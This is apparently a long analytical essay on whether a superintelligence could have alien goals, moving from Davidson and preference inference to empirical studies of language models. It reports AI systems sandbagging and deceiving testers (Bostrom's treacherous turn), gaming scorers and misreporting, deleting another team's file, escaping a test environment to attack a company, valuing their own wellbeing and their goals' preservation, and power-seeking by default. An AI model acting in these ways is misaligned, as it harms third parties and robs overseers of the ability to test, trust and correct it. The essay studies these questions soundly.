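Mantykoski's defence separates intelligence from rationality. Intelligence affects how many concepts a speaker can master. Rationality, as Davidson understands it, is the ability to see how statements bear on one another and on the world, and anyone who speaks a language has it. Mantykoski concludes that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality doesn't. A research article on quantum chromodynamics is still in English, even though most people will never follow it and some may be unable to however long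 they try. Similarly, the Martians could teach us their words for rocks and rain and then use those to define harder ones. The result would be a dialect of English, though most of it might be too difficult for us.

He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that Martians might have senses we lack. A community of colour-blind people might use one word, "gred", for both red and green things. They would notice that visitors with normal vision were unusually good at finding strawberries. Their scientists would conclude that gred things come in two kinds, just as ours talk about ultraviolet light without seeing it.

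But perhaps Williamson means that the Martians surpass us in the way we surpass cats, who have no language. They would then have a "superlanguage", a way of handling information that we can't imagine. Mantykoski replies that a superlanguage would not be a language, because it would not work by means of truth. People and their pets communicate through a simpler system of sounds and gestures, which he calls a sublanguage. The Martians would share the sublanguage and ordinary language with us, but only they would have the superlanguage.

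These replies protect Davidson's theory, but they offer little help to anyone dealing with Martians. A language can be learnable in principle even if no human ever learns it. And if the Martians planned an invasion in a superlanguage, the plan would work equally well whether or not the superlanguage counted as a language. The comparison with cats also depends on Davidson's view that creatures without language have no thoughts, which is hard to believe of a cat waiting outside a mousehole. Cappelen and Dever add that an alien mind might not have the beliefs and desires that an interpreter looks for.

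Williamson's Martians are easy to recognise as minds because they have learned English. A mind that never spoke to us would be harder to recognise. Just as a cat knows that its owner opens tins but not that he is paying off a mortgage, we might notice some of what such a mind did without understanding its other goals.

### Truths that people could state but not understand

Thomas Nagel reached a conclusion like Williamson's in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, but he started from differences among people. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs the argument. Some people have the mental age of a nine-year-old throughout their lives and can never grasp some truths. Beings could exist whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs. So such beings could grasp truths that we never will. Nagel thinks Davidson has to deny this, and he calls the denial a form of idealism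 because it limits what exists to what humans could conceive.

Edward thinks Nagel has explained why the idea of truths beyond our reach is natural, but hasn't answered the philosophers who reject it, and never discusses, for example, Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward then offers an example that allows for such truths without contradicting Davidson. A child who knows the rules of chess is watching a game when one player resigns. The players show him on the board how the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, but he can't follow. Tests show that he can understand simple checkmates but will never understand one like this.

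The child has every concept he needs, because the whole explanation uses words he knows, such as "king" and "move", but it is too long for him to take in. If the losing side had 20 legal replies at each of three turns, a complete explanation would have to cover up to 8,000 lines of play. So someone can have the words to state a truth and still be unable to understand it. Davidson could accept that some truths are beyond us and still insist that all of them could be translated into English.

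Suppose a superintelligence wanted the stones on a beach to satisfy ten million conditions, each as simple as "no white stone touches two grey ones". People could read and check any one condition, and with a computer they could find out whether the beach satisfied them all. But they might never see what the conditions had in common, and to anyone watching, the machine would seem to be moving stones about for no reason.

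### Minds that rewrite themselves

Davidson's interpreter also needs a speaker who stays much the same while the interpreter works. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden describes a "hyperplastic" agent that would not, because it can alter any part of itself as finely as it likes without losing its ability to act or make further alterations. Someone who associates the taste of milk with bad memories might need hours of therapy to break the connection, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find the physical link and cut it.

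Roden borrows a theory of Davidson's called anomalous monism. According to this theory, every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. When we decide what someone believes, we try to make sense of him as a whole, and we may revise our decision when we learn something new about him. Physical measurements don't depend on making sense of anyone. From this, Roden argues as follows:

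1. A hyperplastic agent changes its mind by changing its physical parts.
2. No law determines what it will believe or want after a particular physical change.
3. People get by with rules of thumb, but these work only because human brains keep roughly the same design. A hyperplastic agent's design may change completely.
4. So neither the agent nor anyone else can use its present beliefs and desires to predict its later ones.
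5. Interpreters who rely on charity look for beliefs and desires, so they could not interpret it.

If a friend thinks the bank is open, you can expect him to keep thinking so until he finds the door locked. A hyperplastic agent might delete that belief from its own mind on the way there, with no new evidence. Roden concludes that such agents would have to describe themselves in terms other than beliefs, and state their plans for themselves as physical conditions they could reliably bring about.

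The second step is weaker than the argument needs, because an agent could make useful predictions without strict laws. For example, it could test each alteration on a copy of itself. If it had a final goal, it would have reason to avoid any alteration whose effect on that goal it couldn't foresee. Roden could answer that this assumes the agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, which is what he doubts. But an agent that constantly lost track of what it was doing would have trouble outwitting anyone, so a formidable one would probably keep something stable enough for observers to notice.

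### Why someone picks tea

Even an observer who could predict everything an agent would ever do might not be able to tell what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this using three simple ideas:

- A policy, π, is a complete list of what the agent does in each situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, to represent how much the agent wants it.
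- A planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes.

A planner and a reward function fit an agent if together they produce its policy, written p(R) = π. If a woman always picks tea over coffee, at least three such pairs fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the drink with the higher number |
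| A perverse coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | Picks the drink with the lower number |
| A machine with no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the numbers are |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she turns out to drink coffee after lunch, we can say that the tea-lover likes coffee in the afternoon, that the coffee-lover likes tea in the afternoon and still picks what she dislikes, or that the machine has a rule about lunch. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are more behaviour, and each explanation can be extended to cover them. In fact, any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and acts as she does, so her behaviour can't rule out that she wants only to count sand.

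Nobody would believe that a woman ordering tea in a café prefers coffee and is choosing the drink she likes least. The obvious reason is that a simpler explanation is better. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore tested whether a preference for simplicity is enough to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of its shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. To turn the tea-lover into the perverse coffee-lover, a programmer only has to reverse the signs of the rewards and make the planner pick the lowest number instead of the highest. If the first program were 1,000 bits long, the second might be 1,010. A difference that small could disappear or reverse in another programming language.

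For real people, a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong explanation. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour has to produce her policy, so it can't be much simpler than that policy. The explanation that she has no preferences consists of her policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to treat this as a bias and include its strength, which may differ between chocolate and wine, while the explanation that people have no preferences only has to include what they paid.

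Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such empty explanations are among the simplest, if the programming language can do operations like reversing a sign in a few instructions. They argue, but didn't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex, based on examples like the one about social security numbers and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method of working out what people want.

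The uncertainty would be a serious problem for anyone trying to help. Imagine a waiter who must bring the woman a drink and can't tell whether she loves tea or is a perverse coffee-lover. The right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If he simply picks one, he may lose the full 1. If he tosses a coin, he loses half on average, whichever she prefers, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind. Whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could have lost.

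People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as acting reasonably, and that they didn't get these from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity looks like such an assumption. An interpreter who assumes people are largely reasonable will dismiss the perverse coffee-lover at once.

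Charity is less useful for deciding which of an agent's actions are mistakes. If we assume that everything an agent does is reasonable, we have to conclude that it wanted every result it got, just as we could say that a stone wants to do whatever it does. We can usually recognise people's mistakes because we know what people tend to want. When a woman knocks tea onto her skirt, we know she didn't want it there. If a machine drops a boulder into the sea, we can't tell whether it slipped or wanted the boulder there. Assumptions about behaviour vary even among people, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

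We might not learn what the agent wants even by reading its program. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an online post, describes a machine so simple that we know its whole program. It keeps pressing one button until someone else flips a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until that person flips it back. Perhaps the machine always wants to press the first button, and the switch makes it malfunction. Perhaps it wants to press whichever button the switch indicates. Or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. Under these three interpretations, a person using the switch would be sabotaging the machine, informing it or brainwashing it, respectively.

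For such a simple machine, there may be no fact about which explanation is correct, and none is needed, because they all predict the same behaviour. Their predictions diverge if the agent gets better at reasoning. A tea-lover who became more rational would still order tea, but a coffee-lover who had been ordering tea out of perverse reasoning would switch to coffee. Predicting how a mind would behave as it grew more intelligent would therefore require choosing between explanations that had worked equally well so far.

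### Superconducting cables in an alien machine

Observers may be able to recognise a mind without knowing what it wants. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. If it contains metal pipes, they can guess that the builders chose a hard material so that the pipes would keep their shape. If it contains superconducting cables, which carry electricity without resistance, they can guess, without knowing what the energy is for, that the builders needed to move it without wasting any.

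The inference works because saving energy helps with almost any goal. It still assumes that the builder was not trying to waste energy and failing, but this is a much weaker assumption than a guess about the builder's final goal. Natural processes are a more serious alternative explanation. Rivers drain a valley efficiently, and the veins of a leaf distribute water well, without anyone planning them. But no known natural process would lay miles of superconducting cable and keep it cold enough to work.

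This method can detect only designs that the observers are advanced enough to understand. An eleventh-century visitor would have mistaken the cable for an unusually cold rope, and a superintelligence's best machinery might look like gravel to us. So although finding the cables would be strong evidence of a mind, finding nothing recognisable would be only weak evidence against one.

The cables would not show how intelligent their builder was either, because human engineers can make them. A machine whose performance people could measure but not match would be better evidence. If a cable carried current without loss on a hot day, and no engineer could explain how to make one, people would be like a chess player who doesn't understand Leela's moves but can see that it keeps winning.

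People could follow the cables to learn more about the goal, though probably not enough. The cables might lead to a drill, which would suggest that the builder wanted something underground. It could be mining metal for paperclips or making room for something, and the pipes and cables would look much the same either way.

### When the mind knows that people are watching

Unlike the builders in Arbital's example, a superintelligence that knew people were studying it might choose its behaviour for the effect it would have on them. Bostrom calls the most dangerous version of this the "treacherous turn". A machine with a goal that people would oppose behaves well while they can still stop it, so that they will trust it and release it. It acts on its goal only when it is too powerful for them to resist.

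Such a machine could also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. It might even behave badly and let its programmers destroy it, if it expected them to replace it with another machine that had a similar goal. Bostrom allows that an observer might briefly be able to catch the machine forming the idea that deceiving people would help it, but he adds that it might quickly learn to hide that it had done so. Some existing models already generate text expressing suspicion that they are being tested.

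In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Many philosophers have argued that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that this suffering doesn't seem to serve any purpose, so it probably doesn't, and that this is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to infer that suffering probably has no purpose just because it seems to have none, since God may have reasons that we could never understand.

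According to Danaher, Bostrom rejects the same kind of inference. His critics propose keeping a machine in a simulated environment and testing it many times before releasing it. They argue that if it always seems benevolent, it probably is. Bostrom replies that the machine may be following a longer-term plan than we can understand. In both debates, someone defends a belief about a vastly superior mind by arguing that we can learn little about its intentions from its visible conduct.

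Critics of sceptical theism say that it leaves people unable to act. Almost anyone who found a child tied to a tree in the woods and bleeding to death would call an ambulance. But if apparently pointless suffering may serve some good that we can't imagine, they can't be confident that they ought to help. Danaher sees a similar problem with the treacherous turn. If a machine could hide its intelligence completely, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, or a self-driving car, might already be a superintelligence waiting for the right moment to act.

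Danaher thinks this could be taken in two ways. It may reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity, because we trust machines that have worked well in the past, and refusing to do so would be like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case we should be much more frightened than he is and stop all research on AI. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he points out that suspicion is in one respect more reasonable towards a machine than towards God. If God made everything, then everything we experience is evidence about his intentions, but we would know the machine only from its conduct in an artificial setting.

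How much a good test result should reassure us depends partly on whether a dangerous machine would recognise the test. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a machine has a hidden goal that would lead it to harm people. A machine without such a goal always passes their test. A machine that has one, and doesn't realise it is being tested, passes 20% of the time. If the machine passes once, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.92). If it passes three independent tests, the chance falls below 0.1%. But if a dangerous machine would recognise every test and pass it, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the engineers run.

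If the engineers suspect deception, the machine's good behaviour doesn't reassure them, but it doesn't make the machine more likely to be dangerous either. How worried they should be depends on where the 10% came from. They also needn't suspect everything else. The sun's long record of rising can't be a deception, and a self-driving car that can't hold a conversation is unlikely to be planning one.

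Deception also has to be very reliable to make testing useless. If a dangerous machine recognised only half of its tests, it would pass about 60% of them overall. Ten passes in a row would lower the engineers' estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to less than 0.1%, as long as its chance of recognising each test was independent of the others. That independence is doubtful for a superintelligence. A clue that revealed one test might reveal all of them, and a mind that outwits people in every contest could presumably outwit the people who design the tests.

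A machine that wanted to count grains of sand could work as a helpful assistant for years, apologise for its mistakes, and explain convincingly how much it enjoyed the work. A machine that wanted to help people might behave the same way as one that helped them only so they would give it sand to count. The two would behave differently once they no longer needed anyone's approval, but testers can't safely put a machine in that position, and it might not be fooled if they pretended to.

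## What current AI systems show about alien goals

No existing AI system surpasses people in practically every field, as the being in the thought experiment does. The leading systems are language models, which first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then adjust them to produce more of the answers and actions that score well with human judges or automatic tests.

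Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, which they can't do with an imagined alien. The results are mostly evidence about how likely a superintelligence with alien goals is. Studies of many models can suggest what sort of goals current training methods tend to produce, and whether that changes as models become more capable. If even one trained model had a settled goal of counting sand, that would show that a mind of that ability can have such a goal. But failing to find such a model proves little, because people might not recognise its goal.

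### The dispute over strange drives

Developers can reward what a model does, but they can't directly choose what makes the model do it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training will leave a model with a mix of strange drives that happened to score well. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the rest of their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a mind with such drives would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligence could take over and create it. So, they argue, a superintelligence built with anything like current methods will leave a worthless world.

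Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection. Natural selection favored genes that helped our ancestors leave many descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sweet food and sex, and no particular interest in spreading their genes. The difference hardly mattered until people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Similarly, a model that scored well for helping people might have acquired a drive to get the kind of text that satisfied users tend to type. If it became powerful enough, it might find a way to get that text without involving users at all.

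MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, holds that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, which could be strange or as familiar as conquest. Even careful, well-meaning developers could end up with an AI that has strange drives. Many drives would have earned the same score in training, in the same way that many explanations fit the woman who always picks tea, so developers can't tell from the score alone which ones they got.

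Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, doubts that the drives will be so strange. Natural selection couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model, however, learns what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" before developers start rewarding honest and helpful answers. He accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that learning the concept early makes the model more likely to become motivated by honesty.

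Training on human text is a good reason to expect a model's drives to be familiar, but not necessarily good. The same text also teaches a model what an examiner is, and that some pupils care more about their marks than the subject. Training that rewards high marks could build on those concepts just as easily.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists take a model's bizarre behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't take good behaviour in such situations as a sign that it is easy. He points out that fairly basic training has produced models that usually behave well outside the situations they were trained on. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or to act out a recognisable character. Some models may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. As of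 November 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a goal that seemed really strange.

That record is some evidence against strange goals, though observers more easily notice goals they already have names for. Carlsmith makes a similar point about research that finds recognisable concepts inside models, since researchers can more easily report the concepts they recognise.

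The two sides agree on a good deal. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be strange if we understood how they make decisions, and that more powerful models will be strange too. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this strangeness makes the models unsafe, which is a question about control.

### Consistent preferences and odd exchange rates

A model can have an alien goal only if it has goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences are consistent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders,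 so a model that always answered "A" would show no preference.

One test looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing three options in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

The researchers also tried to sum up each model's answers by giving every outcome a numerical value. The values vary a little from one answer to the next, and the chance that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

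P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² measures how much that value varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1 and the property right has an average value of 0, and σ² is 0.5 for both. The model should then choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such values predicted its choices. More capable models also valued gambles more consistently, at close to the average value of their possible results.

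Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American ones. The team worked this out by asking about different numbers of people and fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*, where U(N) is the value the model places on N lives. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright.

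These values are unwelcome, and presumably nobody at OpenAI chose them, which fits the prediction that training produces preferences its designers didn't intend. But they aren't alien, because people have often valued lives by nationality and put themselves first, although few would have come up with this particular ranking.

It is also unclear how much the model cares about these outcomes. A historian could rank 500 outcomes as Napoleon would have, with few inconsistencies, without sharing his desires. A language model could do the same if it had absorbed a consistent picture of what some character would say. Two findings by Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the values play some role in how the model produces its answers. The researchers could estimate the values from the numbers inside the models, and did so more accurately for larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which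 painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they valued most more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting to save is weaker evidence of caring about it than acting to save it.

More capable models also had increasingly similar values. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. This similarity counts against the idea that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds people actually build. It also makes goals like counting sand less likely, as long as developers keep training models on human writing.

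A less reassuring result came from describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures when the preference was strong, as we would expect from goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Do capable models fail consistently?

An AI that only wants to make paperclips departs from what its builders wanted in the same direction every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether real models fail this way or make mistakes that don't add up to any plan, like a person whose life is a mess.

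They divided each model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model tries again, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

They defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose two programs each write code that has to pass four tests, and each fails one test on every attempt. The first always fails the fourth test, while the second fails a random test each time. Both have an error of 1/4, measured as the average squared distance from a perfect score. The first program's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test three-quarters of the time, so its squared bias is (1/4)², or 1/16, and its variance is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. Its error-incoherence is therefore 3/16 ÷ 1/4, or 75%.

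The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, and the models attempted most of them at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

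As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

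Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%, although variance has more than halved. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent with a fixed goal can still make random mistakes. Leela tries to win every game, but its losing moves probably don't follow any plan. If a sand-counter took a chemistry exam because it needed the qualification, it would try to answer correctly, and its errors would look like anyone else's. The examiners would learn how well it knew chemistry, but not that its goal was to count sand.

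Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that training in their tasks rewarded something close to what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, they expect capable models to pursue it more and more consistently, because variance and failures to learn the objective would both shrink. Their results therefore make an accidental paperclip maker look less likely mainly when developers reward the right thing.

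These findings can be reconciled with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who saw consistency increase with size, because a one-letter answer gives a model no time to drift. A man may know exactly which house he wants to build and still lose track halfway through building it. A superintelligence with an alien goal would need both a stable preference and the ability to act on it through millions of steps. Current models seem to be further along in forming stable preferences than in acting on them over many steps.

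### From insecure code to admiring Nazis

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little training on one narrow task could change a model's behaviour in many others. They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The retrained model suggested that AI should enslave humans, and chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party.

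The result doesn't depend on code or on a particular model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work in which bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations for extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In some cases the researchers needed only to add a single adapter of the smallest kind.

The answers, which include admiration for Nazis, sound like those of a cartoonish human villain, and people can easily see what is wrong with them. Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The replies contained the same flaws, but the model didn't become villainous. Apparently the flawed code mattered less than the kind of character who would give someone that code without a warning, and human writing contains many such characters.

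*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this reading. It found that models' internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly they would answer particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the training drew partly on something the models had already learned.

Other features don't fit a human villain. A person who secretly hated humanity wouldn't forget it in four conversations out of five, as the altered models seemed to. The models could also refuse a direct request for help with something harmful, which a committed villain would presumably want to give. And we wouldn't expect a person who gave reckless advice about extreme sports to develop new opinions about enslaving people, as models trained on such advice did. The content is human, but the way it spreads from one subject to another is stranger.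 These experiments measured how bad the answers were, not how human they were, so they don't settle whether the behavior is humanlike.

Experiments that trained models to write flawed code give modest support to the claim that intelligence doesn't fix what an agent aims at. The training changed what the models said about power and harm without making them much more or less intelligent. The results fall well short of showing an alien final goal, because they don't show the models pursuing one aim across different situations. Both sides of the dispute over how likely strange drives are can cite these results. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the unintended effects of training, and Carlsmith can reply that those effects took a familiar form.

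### How often models cheat

Models from different developers can behave very differently. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives the rates for nine of the 20 models, including those reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

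| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and two Google models are more than fifty percentage points apart. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was using and didn't file a report.

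Cheating rates also depend on the test. On the earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models from four developers cheated between 0% and 13.9% of the time. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

None of this is evidence of an alien final goal. A student who copies his neighbour's answers has an ordinary goal, which is to pass the exam. The agent that deleted the file may have been trying to do exactly what the user asked, with too little regard for everyone else. People who see only the cheating can't tell whether the system's final goal is to finish the task, get a high score or count the grains of sand on a beach.

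In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they weren't supposed to have, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seem to have gone to these extremes to get a good mark, though someone who saw only the attack might have suspected a plot against humanity.

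An agent with a settled final goal should also pursue it in different surroundings, but how often current agents cheat depends heavily on what other agents are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. An agent that cared only about its score might do the same, since it would have learned that cheats get accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which looks more like imitation than the pursuit of any goal, because a careful score-seeker would have avoided it.

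Cheating may still be a warning, according to a view quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A model might cheat because it has come to want high scores for their own sake, whether or not anyone benefits from the work, and that would count as an alien goal. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* names some form of this desire as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive in AI, and notes that developers could easily satisfy it by giving the model a high score.

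To look for such a motive, testers would have to separate scoring well from doing the task. They could let a model choose between repairing a program for a score of zero and leaving it broken for full marks. A model that wanted to help would repair the program. If a model repeatedly chose the marks, across many kinds of task and even when nobody would ever use the score, that would be better evidence of an alien goal than any cheating rate. A low cheating rate wouldn't rule out an alien goal, because a sand-counter might behave well to win people's trust.

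## What the pairing implies for control

People can't expect to outthink a superintelligence, and if its goals are alien, they can't rely on it to want what they want. They might still predict some of what it will do, choose its goals before it becomes powerful, or train it to behave well whatever its motives. They might also check its work or bargain with it. Each method rests on an assumption that could be false.

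### Predicting a machine without knowing its goal

Suppose one machine wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and another wants to paint a company's logo across the face of the moon. The goals are unrelated, but both require resources. The first machine needs processors and electricity, and the second needs rockets, paint and factories to make them. Either machine will fail if someone switches it off too early. So even without knowing which of the two goals a machine had, we could guess that it would try to secure a supply of energy and keep itself running.

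Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. He lists five: survival, keeping their goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. People might therefore be able to predict some of a superintelligence's actions without knowing its goal. This differs from the case of Deep Blue, whose programmers knew it was trying to win at chess but couldn't predict its moves.

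Such a prediction would at least suggest what to guard, like power stations and bank accounts. It would also be bad news, because people need the same energy and materials and are the most likely to switch the machine off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he works to earn it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So showing that power is useful to a machine doesn't show that the machine would disempower everyone to get it.

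This is a good objection to the general argument, but it depends on the machine having something like Thorstad's scruples, and a machine that wants only digits of pi has none. A machine with a dozen alien goals might have to balance them, as he balances money against fairness, but that would protect people only if at least one of the goals gave it a reason to spare them.

### When power is useful by default

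The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of Bostrom's claim holds for an agent whose goals are completely unknown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he describes an agent that makes a series of choices and ends up with one of several outcomes, depending partly on chance. At any point it can choose from a set of gambles, each of which assigns a probability to each outcome. The wider the set, the more power the agent has. To represent ignorance about its goals, Tarsney draws its preferences at random, with no outcome more likely than another to be its favourite.

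Suppose shutdown leads to outcome A, while staying on lets the agent choose among A, B and C. Two out of three agents with random goals will prefer to stay on, because they like B or C best. The third will be indifferent, since it can get A either way. In general, if one position offers every option another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra options would improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, it will almost certainly choose that position.

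Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. So does free information, which the agent can always ignore. Tarsney thinks resources such as money, energy and computing power fit it less well, because few of them help with every possible goal.

Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, and then it may be unclear which position has more power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule out one and leave the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disastrous outcome should rule it out, while an agent that cares about achieving only one outcome should raise its chance to 1/2. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, because the choice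 in cases like this depends on what kind of preferences they have.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is more useful when the agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No position could be better for it, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, so most agents would seek it unless trying would greatly set back their goals or they already expected to do very well without it. An agent surrounded by strong rivals is harder to predict, because seeking power would be risky and might mean losing things it wanted, such as a quiet life. People can therefore predict a superintelligence's pursuit of power most confidently when it is in a position to succeed, which is also when the warning would help them least.

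One agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will all accept any toppings that anyone suggests, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and none will give way, as when a machine wants to flood a valley and the people living there don't want to leave.

### What random desires would lead to

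In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines an agent, Sia, with random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, keep her existing desires, and make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

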